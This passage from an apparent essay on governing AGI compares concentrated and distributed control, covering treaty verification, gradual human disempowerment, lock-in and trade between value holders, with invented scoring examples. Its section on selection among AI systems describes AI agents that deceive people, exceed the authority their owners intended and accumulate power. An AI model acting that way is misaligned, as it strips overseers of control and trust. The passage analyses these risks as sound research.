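Inspectors also see only the sites they know about. Suppose a state hides 5 per cent of its chips, and better software makes every chip ten times as productive while the treaty is in force. The hidden chips can then do half as much work as all the state's chips could when it signed. A treaty that limits only the number of chips would therefore have to become stricter every year.

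Binding promises are harder to make, because a state that trained its AI systems to obey a treaty, and proved this to its rivals, could later retrain them or build others without the restriction. A promise is more credible if breaking it is physically difficult, as with the data centres that Forethought's coalition would keep outside the US.

Fearon's point about warnings also applies here. A statement that a state can make without risk or sacrifice is weak evidence, because a state with bad intentions would make it too. Admitting foreign inspectors or handing over a kill switch is more convincing, because a state that planned to cheat would be reluctant to do either. But some convincing signals are dangerous. For example, mobilising an army to deter a war shows resolve but can also start one.

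Time is the main obstacle. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. In a fast intelligence explosion, states might have months. Verification methods developed and tested before AGI would be much more useful than ones states start designing during a crisis. Bostrom notes that better surveillance could help with this, but he thinks it just as plausible that stronger control at home would make conflict between states worse.

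### The worst number of holders for each danger

| Independent holders | Misuse by individuals | War |
|---|---|---|
| One | Lowest, if the holder controls access | No other holder to fight, but outsiders may attack before it becomes too strong |
| Two to ten | Low | The main danger, above all while one is overtaking another |
| Thousands | Depends on how much harm one person can do | States can still fight, but none has AGI to itself |
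| Millions | Highest until defences are ready | The same |

A single holder of AGI is the safest arrangement against both misuse and war, but only once it exists, because the attempt to create one could start a war. A few powers of roughly equal strength are most dangerous when AI progress is fast and secret. With millions of holders, the worst period is between the release of a dangerous capability and the arrival of physical defences against it. States would still exist under wide distribution, and a large state with a million times as many chips as a private owner could threaten its neighbours.

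In the running example, leaving out seizures of power, the coalition scores 70 and the three rival firms score 67 if alignment works. Suppose the firms are in different countries, and a war that does permanent damage scores 10. If the coalition has a 10 per cent chance of provoking such a war with a country it left out, its score falls to 64. The rivals score about the same with a 5 per cent chance of war, so the coalition loses its lead if its risk of war is five percentage points higher than theirs.

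Suppose that wide distribution under enforced rules scores 80 if nothing goes wrong, and that a million people hold AGI while defences improve as in the earlier calculation. If they receive it immediately, the chance of a catastrophe is 86 per cent and the score drops to about 20. If they receive it three years later, the chance is 22 per cent and the score is about 65, slightly higher than for either the coalition or the rivals.

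## What long competition does to human influence and values

A world with many holders of AGI could avoid catastrophe and war and still go wrong slowly. If the holders compete freely for centuries, those that spend everything on growth will end up with more than those that also spend on leisure, art or caring for people. This is the main long-run argument against decentralised AGI. It applies even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants, because the owners who want growth above all else will gradually own more of the world.

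### One percentage point a year

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and each could grow by 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends 1 per cent of its wealth each year on things it enjoys, so it grows by 9 per cent. With continuous growth, the slower group's share of the total after t years is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.01t)).

| Years | Slower group's share |
|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5% |
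| 100 | 27% |
| 200 | 12% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% |

After 100 years the slower group is about 8,100 times as rich as when it started, and nobody has taken anything from it. It has lost influence only relative to the other group.

Growth at these rates has to stop eventually, because matter and energy are limited. If law or good defences protect property, the slower group keeps the share it has when growth stops, which is 45 per cent after 20 years or 27 per cent after 100. Otherwise, the faster group can go on expanding by taking what the slower one has, and the slower group's share could keep falling as in the table.

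### Bostrom's two bad endings

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways such competition could end. In the first, people run copies of their minds on computers and rent modules to handle arithmetic, then language, and finally to manage their lives better than they can. Those who prefer to do these things themselves lose out to more efficient competitors. The result might be a rich and technologically advanced society that contains no conscious beings, so nobody benefits from its wealth. In the second outcome, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work, because anyone who stops for music or friendship produces less.

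Bostrom doesn't claim that either will happen. He argues that we can't be confident evolution will keep leading somewhere good just because it has led to minds and civilisation. Past success is weak evidence, because even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, any observers would be on one of the few where it survived.

People today can be inefficient and still get by, partly because they don't try to have as many children as possible and because children take years to grow up. As a result, the economy has grown faster than the population for two centuries. Software minds that can copy themselves would have neither limit. They could double their numbers within days, and a government that guaranteed an income to every copy would soon go bankrupt. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of this kind, where copied human minds compete for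 work and wages fall close to the cost of keeping a copy running. His workers still have recognisably human minds, but Bostrom fears competition would eventually replace those too.

A more hopeful view is that competition produced human values. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) traces them to Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until resources run short, and argues that they are less arbitrary than many people assume. If so, competition between AIs might also produce something people would recognise as good.

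But AIs would compete under different conditions. Bostrom notes that many animals use extravagant displays to attract mates, while software can reproduce without a mate. Music and humour may also have helped people show qualities that others couldn't see directly. Advanced minds could prove those qualities by letting an auditor inspect them, much as lenders today check bank statements instead of judging a borrower's wealth by their watch. We therefore have less reason to expect competition to preserve music than cooperation, which might well survive because it is useful to almost any agent.

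### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection could favour undesirable AI agents long before anyone can copy a human mind. Companies and armies want agents that get results, and the most successful agents may be those that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls a trait selfish if it expands the influence of AIs at people's expense, even if the AIs intend no harm. By this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps engineers build a successor that is more intelligent but harder to understand.

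A small advantage is enough to spread such a trait. Suppose 1 per cent of AI agents take on more authority than their owners intended, and in each generation firms copy these agents 10 per cent more often than other agents because they get more done. After about 48 generations, half of all agents would have the trait.

However, people currently choose which AI systems to copy, so the process is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. Developers can select against agents that exceed their authority, much as breeders can select against aggression. But they have to notice the trait first, and a firm that rejects profitable agents loses business to firms that accept them. Hendrycks suggests designing agents' motivations carefully, limiting what agents can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. All three would work better if competing firms had to adopt them together.

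### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control step by step, without any AI planning to take it. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People visibly influence these systems by voting and shopping. The need for human work also gives people influence, but this is less visible because no society has ever been without that need.

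The economy is the clearest case. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output, and labour has received about 60 per cent of output for more than a century. AI could weaken both links between people and production:

1. Firms replace workers with AI, which they can copy cheaply and run without breaks. Employers also pay payroll taxes and must follow safety rules for human staff, but face few equivalent costs for AI.
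2. Firms that insist on human supervision make slower decisions and lose business to firms that don't.
3. Employers and families stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes AI harder to do without.
4. As wages fall, people have less money to spend, and firms have less reason to make what people want.

People might still become richer in absolute terms through investments or government payments while losing relative influence. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse outcome, in which AI firms outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even basic goods.

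Culture could change in the same way once AI produces much of the news, art and companionship. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of the whole process, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it cites the political effects of social media algorithms, though researchers still disagree about how large those effects are.

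The way people use chatbots may show early signs of people losing power. The concern in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is a user who comes to see the world wrongly, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. The paper doesn't treat all deference to AI as a loss of power. A patient who follows good medical advice, for example, hasn't lost any. The paper also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents working alone.

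In the last step, the state may come to depend less on its citizens. A government that taxes workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue comes from AI companies instead, it has less reason to listen to citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with countries that depend on oil revenue. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia better illustrates how citizens can receive a good income but have little political say. Norway also produces oil and has stayed democratic, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. That suggests protecting citizens' influence before the AI revenue arrives.

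Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, citizens might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a similar failure, which he calls a production web. In this scenario, companies automate their management one after another and trade more and more with each other. Together they eventually use up resources that people need to live, although nobody intended this. Shutting down one company wouldn't help, because a competitor would take over its business.

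### What the critics and the models add

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), handing work to AI permanently disempowers people only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. A parliament that lets AI draft all its laws still has influence if it can reject a draft, hire other advisers and change the system's instructions. An analyst should therefore ask both how many tasks AI performs and whether people could still take them back. Occasional trials, such as a tax office working without its AI for a week each year, would help answer the second question.

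Barak disputes that markets must lead people to give up control. In *All Watched Over*, he argues that the economy depends on what people value, as the price of gold shows, and that concepts such as labour and GDP may not make sense after AGI. That is a good reason not to project today's economy too far ahead. But people's values shape an economy only while people have money to spend or can make its rules.

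*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted. Mass unemployment could cause strikes or a political revolt long before people lost the power to act, and a government might then restrict automation. Whether a revolt came in time would depend partly on how suddenly people lost their jobs.

An economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows two ways AI could displace human workers. If firms mix human and machine workers, they may reduce the human share gradually as AI improves. If some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can put all the human firms out of business at once. Suppose human firms make a product for €10 and machine firms for €10.50. If the machine firms' costs fall by 10 per cent, to €9.45, customers who care only about price will switch. Employment figures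 might not change until then, so an analyst should also compare costs. A sudden loss of jobs would be more painful, but it might provoke a political response that a gradual one wouldn't.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates how governments might lose the ability to govern without AI. In the model, AI systems draw attention to visible crises, and institutions move money and experts away from long-term work. Eventually the institutions no longer have the staff to question the AI's decisions, and the AI's outdated goals remain in force. Human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions. These figures are weak evidence, because nobody has data from a government run by AGI to test the assumed feedback. Sahoo's proposed remedy is still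 useful. Governments could protect the budgets of long-term institutions and reserve some important decisions for people, accepting that this would be slower.

### Who owns the machines

People might keep their influence without jobs if they owned the machines. In a 2025 talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard, the guard's work still serves their care for their children. AI could likewise do all the work while people decided what the work was for.

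How many people would have that choice depends on who owns capital. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The richest tenth earn a quarter of the wages and own 80 per cent of the capital, so everyone else receives 45 in wages and 8 from capital, or 53 in total. After AGI, output is ten times as large, wages fall to zero and all income goes to owners of capital. Everyone else now receives 20 per cent of 1,000, or 200. They are almost four times as rich, but their share of income has fallen from 53 to 20 per cent, and they can no longer bargain by withholding their work.

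The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in late 2025 that inequality would then keep growing, because the rich save a larger share of their income and nobody else could catch up by working. They thought the way to stop this was a steeply progressive tax on capital, which countries would have to coordinate.

One objection is that some human work might keep its value because customers want a human priest or poet. Carlsmith thinks this underestimates how uncompetitive human labour would become in nearly every field, and notes that the customers would still need money. Another objection is that owners might lose their property. Shares and land titles have value only while somebody enforces them, and AI systems or a government with an AI army might stop doing so. Under a single ruler with overwhelming force, people would keep their property only as long as the ruler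 allowed it. The argument about inequality therefore applies mainly to decentralised worlds with working courts.

Broad ownership would reduce both inequality and the temptation to abolish property, since more people would have a reason to defend it. The token-tax paper recommends that governments tax AI use early, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. But equal shares at the start wouldn't be enough in the very long run, because some owners would spend more than others. The first table shows the effect of a one-percentage-point difference after a century.

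### Copying the winning strategy

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, sets out the idea that people with good values might avoid falling behind by copying what their competitors do. Whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent, gain a similar amount of influence, and use it for their own ends.

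In the growth example, the slower group could postpone its spending. If growth stopped after 100 years, the group would then own half of everything instead of 27 per cent. But several generations would have to give up their enjoyment for people not yet born, and each could decide to leave the saving to the next.

Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, objected in the comments that people make mistakes about what they want and how to get it. An AI that defers to their judgement will repeat those mistakes, while an unaligned AI can exploit them. People might also not understand the strategy they needed to copy. Christiano replied that they could leave the details to their AI, asking it to make money and keep them in control of that money. This answers the objection only if they can trust the AI's explanation of whether they are still in control. Christiano himself worried that some people would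 hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

### When copying fails

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off by their own standards, so everyone would gain from an agreement. Examples include arms races and the wasteful race to colonise space that Hanson called "burning the cosmic commons". Such agreements may become easier to reach as technology for verifying promises improves.

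In the second, one competitor's values give it an advantage, and it has no reason to agree to stop. Carlsmith's example is an agent he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose it can burn an entire galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for something else, even making paperclips, wouldn't do this. On a journey of 100 million light years at close to the speed of light, the locust would arrive about a million years earlier.

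Some people have told Carlsmith that defence will be easier than attack in space, so such agents couldn't drive others out. He isn't convinced that anyone can know this. Even if it's true, strong defences protect whoever arrives first, which could make a small advantage in speed more valuable.

Other differences in values could also be a disadvantage:

- Some agents refuse to lie or steal, while their competitors don't.
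- People have bodies that need food and air, which their AI has to protect.
- It costs something to make sure that copies and descendants keep the same values, and some agents don't care whether they do.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.

Carlsmith doesn't assume that a world of locusts would be worthless. Locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships, and any intelligence that can reflect on itself might be conscious. Competition could also preserve some variety, because there might be no single best strategy, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Still, he finds it plausible that unlimited competition would be terrible, and concludes that the best futures would need to restrict it.

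### Property, taxes and agreements

Secure property would let the slower group survive, but Bostrom gives three reasons it might not be enough. Powerful growth-seeking agents could steal property or influence the law in their favour. The slower group's descendants might come to care only about growth. And if many people want some worthwhile life to exist in the far future, each may leave the others to pay for it.

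He suggests taxing the most ruthless forms of efficiency and subsidising agents that live worthwhile lives. In the growth example, a small transfer would keep the slower group's share of wealth from shrinking towards zero. If the faster group gave the slower one 0.1 per cent of its wealth each year, the slower group's share would fall to 10 per cent and then stay there. A transfer of 0.5 per cent would keep the two groups equal. In either case, the faster group would still grow by at least 9.5 per cent a year.

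The difficulty is getting every country to join. Suppose one bloc keeps the slower group's share at 10 per cent by this method, so the bloc as a whole grows by 9.9 per cent a year, while a bloc of the same size that pursues only growth grows by 10 per cent. The first bloc's share of the world then takes 1,000 years to fall to 27 per cent, rather than 100 years. Local rules therefore delay the process without stopping it, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run.

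But a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense doesn't need a single ruler. Several independent powers could form one by agreeing on a common tax and a ban on creating locusts, with no power able to change the rules alone. His argument therefore supports binding common rules, and it favours a single ruler only if independent powers can't agree on them. They could agree more easily before large growth-seeking agents existed, since such agents would have a vote or an army of their own. AI agents that bargain on people's behalf might help negotiate the agreement.

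### Would a single ruler avoid the problem?

A single world government could spend on things other than growth without losing ground to a rival. But it could still stop needing people if AI did the work and provided the revenue. It would then have even less reason to listen to citizens than one of several rival states would, because its citizens couldn't move elsewhere. Competition can also continue inside the government. If departments compete for money and AI systems compete to be copied, selection will favour whatever traits win those contests, so Bostrom's singleton would have to regulate its own members too.

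Preventing this might require very close control. Carlsmith says a regime that suppresses every possible rival is like Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. Such a regime could also stop people from learning that its values were wrong, which could lock those values in for a very long time.

A ruler's values can also change without any competition. If a single ruler has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of permanently ceasing to care about people, the chance that this happens within 1,000 years is 63 per cent. If ten powers each face the same risk independently, the chance that all ten have stopped caring by then is only about 1 per cent. But if one that had stopped caring also grew a percentage point a year faster than the rest, it would hold most of the world's wealth within a few centuries. Having many powers therefore protects well against random changes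 in values, but poorly against changes that help a power grow.

### Adding the slow loss of influence to the scores

In the running example, if alignment works and we leave out war and seizures of power by small groups, the coalition scores 70 and the rival firms score 67. Suppose a world where people survive but permanently lose their influence scores 20. The table uses invented chances of that outcome.

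| Arrangement | Chance that people lose their influence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals without common rules | 40% | 48 |
| Rivals with common rules | 15% | 60 |
| Coalition that protects its citizens' influence | 15% | 62.5 |
| Coalition that stops needing its citizens | 40% | 50 |

The rivals gain 12 points from common rules, and the coalition gains 12.5 from protecting its citizens' influence. If both arrangements have the same chance of losing human influence, they differ by only about two points. To stay ahead of rivals with common rules, the coalition has to keep its own chance of losing that influence below about 20 per cent.

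## How good the surviving futures would be

Two worlds can both avoid takeover, tyranny and war and still differ greatly in value. Trillions of digital minds might live well alongside people in one, while in the other people own those minds and use them as cheap labour, and no voter objects. Giving both worlds the same high score because people survive in both would miss this difference, which could last as long as civilisation does.

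### How far a good world could fall short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's Better Futures series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) value futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve is 1. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. They call any future worth at least 0.5 "mostly great".

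Their test case is a world of a hundred billion happy people who live as they like, with no war and very little animal suffering. Most people would be delighted with it, but on many moral views it could still lose most of the achievable value. It might be far too small. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value rises in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. It might also keep digital minds as property, or give them votes and let them outvote everyone else. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. The inhabitants might never notice these flaws, because none of the flaws would necessarily make them unhappy.

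In a simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one better than 99.9 per cent of them scores 0.48. Multiplying lets one low factor pull down the whole score, so the model partly assumes its conclusion that most futures score low. If the factors were averaged instead, a typical future would score 0.5. A world that scores 0.03 could still be wonderful by today's standards.

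### Why early decisions could last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would allow an institution to pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By lock-in they mean that some important feature of the future is uncertain before a certain date and much less uncertain afterwards. An institution that wanted this would have to do three things:

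1. **Preserve its goals.** The authors of a written constitution cannot say how it applies to cases they never imagined. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understands its goals and consult it about each new case. Extra copies would protect the mind from damage. If each of three copies had a one-in-a-million chance of an error at the same point, and the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about three times in a trillion.
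2. **Keep its workers loyal.** AI systems would do all the essential work. The institution could reset them often to a version it had tested, have them check one another, and refer hard questions to an original copy that had had no time to change.
3. **Survive disruption.** It could spread its equipment around the world and keep power sources that work without sunlight, in case a volcano or an asteroid filled the sky with dust. If it had no military rival, it would mainly need to stop anyone from building comparable weapons or escaping into space.

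AGI could remove many of the things that brought down past regimes, though ageing may have mattered less than people expect. One analysis that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

The second step is the least certain, because an AI that keeps learning might change its goals, as people do. An institution that feared this could prevent its AI systems from considering arguments that might change their goals, even if this ended philosophy.

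Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such an institution is possible, not that anyone would build one. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky counts lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Lock-in could also happen gradually. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines a world government that can hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then secures another forty. If its risk of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, it has an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. The earlier estimate of how often singletons break up assumed the same risk every year, so it doesn't apply to a government like this.

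Distributed control could become just as permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one first can keep it. MacAskill thinks a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. A first-come, first-served rule could therefore fix the ownership of nearly everything within years or decades of AGI. The resulting societies might be very varied, but any cruel ones would be as secure as the rest.

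Some things may be worth making permanent, such as a ban on slavery. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that could be changed only by a few chosen means, such as votes or moral reflection. There is a strong case for leaving room for such change, because nobody has a finished plan for the long run. In a discussion of life after AGI with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the moral philosopher MacAskill said he had "no clue" what the good society would look like.

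### Would everyone come to agree?

Who controlled AGI would matter less if everyone eventually reached the same correct view of what is good and acted on it. Even a dictator would eventually do so, with help from a superintelligent adviser. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also part of the Better Futures series, reports that a surprising number of early readers believed this would happen, though MacAskill and Moorhouse don't believe it themselves.

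People today mostly agree that health and wealth are good, but people with very different goals can agree on this because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people have to decide what to use them for. Someone who values only pleasant experiences might want to fill a galaxy with minds in constant bliss, while someone who values achievement would see that as a waste.

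Better advice may not settle such disagreements. If there is an objective moral truth, it could be so strange that people would avoid learning it, or wouldn't act on it if they did. If there isn't one, people who start from different intuitions have no shared answer to converge on. Even two people who wanted as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences were happiest.

Greater wealth might make people more generous, since they could spend only a tiny fraction of it on themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn roughly $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away about $50 billion. Very rich people could also have desires that no amount of wealth would satisfy, such as having more copies of themselves or more monuments than their rivals.

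Forethought puts more hope in a minority who find the right view and trade with everyone else. This minority could be as few as one person in a million. At that rate, a random group of 100 million people would include about 100 of them, but a single ruler would almost certainly not be one. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at below 1 per cent of the best achievable. He raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent because of these arguments about agreement and trade.

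### What many holders add

Trade works when people want different things. Suppose most people want a comfortable life near home, while a few want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority can keep the Milky Way and the few can take the other galaxies, and both get nearly everything they want. Groups can also use the same resources. If one values bliss and another wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. AI could make such bargains easier to find and enforce.

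Similar aims can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two groups that each want every galaxy for the worship of a different god have little to offer each other. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic aims with no natural limit, such people make up about one in 100 of all those with unlimited aims. Trade could raise the altruists' share of distant resources roughly tenfold if everyone with limited aims sold their shares, but they would still have to divide the universe with the other 99% of people whose aims are unlimited.

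Many holders can also run more experiments. If each of 20 societies has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding a much better way to live, the chance that at least one will is 64 per cent. The others gain only if they can see the result and are willing to copy it. A society that designs its children to share its present values may be unwilling to copy it. MacAskill worries that moral progress depends partly on new generations who don't inherit all their parents' opinions.

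A single ruler loses most of this because they have nobody to trade with and no outside society to learn from. MacAskill adds that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

Some people value pluralism for its own sake as well as for its results. Forethought's 2024 note on western AGI projects calls it unfair for power to concentrate and leave most people with less influence and less chance to flourish. It adds that this would probably make humanity less likely to reflect together and explore many kinds of future. But giving every living person a share doesn't make the division fair to everyone it affects. Forethought's case for a coalition points out that most beings whose interests matter are future people, animals or digital minds, who would have no vote under either a coalition or a global democracy.

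### What many holders make harder to forbid

Groups that can bargain can also threaten each other. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat millions of animals unless Bob hands over his resources. If he gives in, she uses them for things he considers worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, by his own standards, Bob would have been better off if Alice had never existed. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they have even if no one carries out a threat.

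MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they haven't studied threats closely. Little has been published on them, partly because researchers fear that writing about the subject would make threats more likely. It also isn't obvious that a legal system could stop threats and still be acceptable to every group.

Groups could also mistreat beings under their control even if they wanted nothing from outsiders, which was part of Yudkowsky's objection to a world of many powers. But sharing control doesn't by itself increase the expected amount of cruelty. If 5 per cent of possible controllers are cruel, sharing puts 5 per cent of resources in cruel hands for certain, while a lone controller brings a 5 per cent chance that all resources end up in cruel hands.

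A common rule could do better than either if the other 95 per cent agreed to forbid cruelty and could enforce the ban. But they might divide up space before they agree on anything, and afterwards nobody could enforce a rule light years away. A majority with the power to forbid cruelty could also ban something that only a minority values, even if that minority is right about its importance.

### One controller or many: a worked example

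Suppose a fraction q of possible controllers have good values, and everything the others do is worth nothing. The future's value is then proportional to the share of resources that the good controllers hold, reaching 100 if they hold everything.

A lone controller picked at random is good with probability q, so the expected value is 100 × q. If everyone shares control equally, the good ones hold a fraction q of the resources, and the value is again 100 × q. With q at 10 per cent, both come to 10. A lone controller is a gamble between 100 and 0, and sharing gives 10 for certain. Neither is better on average, so any difference has to come from something the simple case leaves out. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

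**Trade makes sharing better.** Suppose 10 per cent of the groups are good, 30 per cent want distant galaxies for something worthless, and 60 per cent want only a comfortable life nearby. The groups that want comfort keep 1 per cent of their resources and trade the rest to the other two for resources near home. If the buyers get shares in proportion to their wealth, a quarter of what is sold goes to the good groups. They end up with about 25 per cent of everything, so sharing now scores 25. A lone controller still scores 10, because one who wants only comfort has no one to sell the other galaxies to.

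**Who takes power can matter too.** If the struggle for power favours bad people, a lone controller might have only a 5 per cent chance of being good, and would score 5.

**One destructive group can make sharing worse.** Suppose each group has an independent 1 per cent chance of being willing and able to ruin the future for everyone. The table shows the results if ruin is worth 0 and if it is worth −100, which is as bad as the best future is good. The lone controller has a 10 per cent chance of being good.

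| Who holds control | Score if ruin is worth 0 | Score if ruin is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| A lone controller | 10 | 9 |
| 10 groups that trade | 23 | 13 |
| 100 groups that trade | 9 | −54 |
| 1,000 groups that trade | About 0 | −100 |

In the first case, sharing beats the lone controller as long as there are no more than 91 groups. In the second, the limit is 13. If a common rule stopped 99 per cent of spoilers, 1,000 groups would do as well as ten would without it.

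Threats can do similar damage even if nobody can ruin everything. Suppose the trading groups use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats. Sharing then drops below the lone controller's 10 if each unit used for threats does more than 15 times as much harm as the best use of a unit does good. That could well happen, because some terrible things may take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them.

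### How the answer depends on ethics

The tie at 10 depended on value rising in proportion to resources. Many people think a second perfect galaxy adds less value than the first. Suppose value reaches its maximum once good groups control 10 per cent of the universe. Sharing then scores 100 even without trade, while a lone controller still scores 10. At the other extreme, if a future has value only when one plan governs all of it, sharing scores zero unless everyone agrees on the plan.

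Forethought examines what trade could achieve under several moral views, assuming that at least a minority aims at what is truly good. The table simplifies the results.

| How value works | If nobody carries out threats | If threats use up a small but meaningful share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| There is a limit to how good things can get, and ordinary harms can be offset | A mostly great future is likely | Still likely |
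| There is a limit, and harms count for much more than benefits | Likely | Unlikely |
| There is a limit, and good and bad count separately | Likely | Unlikely, and the total could be negative |
| Value rises in proportion to resources | Unlikely, unless the right view combines easily with others | Unlikely or uncertain |

The third row needs some explanation. If the good in the world can count for at most 100 and the bad for at most −100, a huge civilisation might reach both limits and total zero. More good would not raise the total, so even a small proportion of cruelty in a very large universe could cancel out all the good.

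According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, someone who sets a limit on the value of the whole universe is close to the last row in practice, because the universe probably contains many other civilisations and humanity's contribution would be too small a part of the total to come near the limit.

Simple sharing and a lone controller tie at 10 points each, but fairness can break the tie. An analyst who thinks a fair division is worth 5 points in itself would score simple sharing at 15. The same analyst should prefer a lone controller if, under sharing, spoilers and threats destroy more value than fairness and trade together add.

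If there is one best future and careful thought leads most people to it, q is high and who holds power matters less, as long as nobody stops the thinking too early. If what is best differs from person to person, each analyst has a different q. Someone with unusual values should expect very few possible rulers to share them, so they would have almost no chance of getting what they want under a lone controller. If power were divided, they could get most of what they want from a small share, provided their wishes are modest.

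### The running example on a demanding view

The coalition earlier scored 70 and the rival firms 67, based only on whether control stayed distributed. Those scores rest on the assumption that most surviving worlds are fairly close to the best possible. Suppose an analyst holds a demanding moral view on which most are not, and scores a world where many groups trade freely at 25 and one where a few people decide everything at 5, as in the worked example.

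The rivals had a 68 per cent chance of staying rivals, so they score about 18.6. The coalition had a 60 per cent chance of its good version, so it scores 17 if that version spreads control widely enough to allow the same trade. The order has reversed because control by a few is now a much bigger loss. But if the coalition can prevent threats and the rivals can't, the coalition scores higher again once threats lower the value of the rivals' trading world by more than about 2.4 of its 25 points.

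## What a decentralised ecosystem would do after AGI

On the demanding moral view, the rival firms' lead depended on trade and on keeping threats rare, but having many groups doesn't guarantee either. Somebody has to find trading partners, enforce bargains, expose cheats and protect ordinary people's machines, and in a decentralised world people, firms and AI systems would have to share that work.

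| Job | How it would work | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the strongest actors | Rivals, auditors and customers test their systems and publish the faults | Access to the systems that firms use internally | Inspectors see only what the firm sells |
| Defend ordinary systems | Many people find flaws and share the fixes | Time and money to install the fixes | Old machines never get them |
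| Bargain on people's behalf | Personal AI agents find partners, agree terms and check delivery | Loyal agents, fair starting rights and courts | Rich parties outbid poor ones |
| Forecast and check facts | Many AI forecasters compete, with public scores | Independent sources and questions with clear answers | All the forecasters make the same mistake |
| Offer somewhere else to go | Users take their data and agents to another supplier | Several good suppliers and portable data | Every supplier imposes the same restriction |

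### Defence, inspection and forecasting

Duettmann has listed technologies that could help with several of these jobs. One of her examples for defence is seL4, a small operating-system core that controls which parts of a machine each program can use. Each program gets only the access it needs, and seL4's developers have proved mathematically that it keeps programs apart. Autonomous systems built on it withstood a hacking challenge from DARPA, the US defence research agency. In a hospital pump built this way, an intruder who broke into the network software couldn't change the dose. The proof covers only the core, though, so a badly written dosing program could still harm a patient.

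Duettmann also wants the US National Security Agency to tell American companies about the security flaws it has found or bought in their products, and to give them time to fix the flaws before publication. That would help defenders quickly, but the agency would have to give up some of its means of spying.

Outsiders often find faults in AI models that the developer's testers missed, so she suggests giving them access earlier. Developers are reluctant partly because someone might copy the weights. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, might reduce that worry. An outside organisation could then train a model on its own data without being able to steal the model. The method isn't yet practical for large AI systems.

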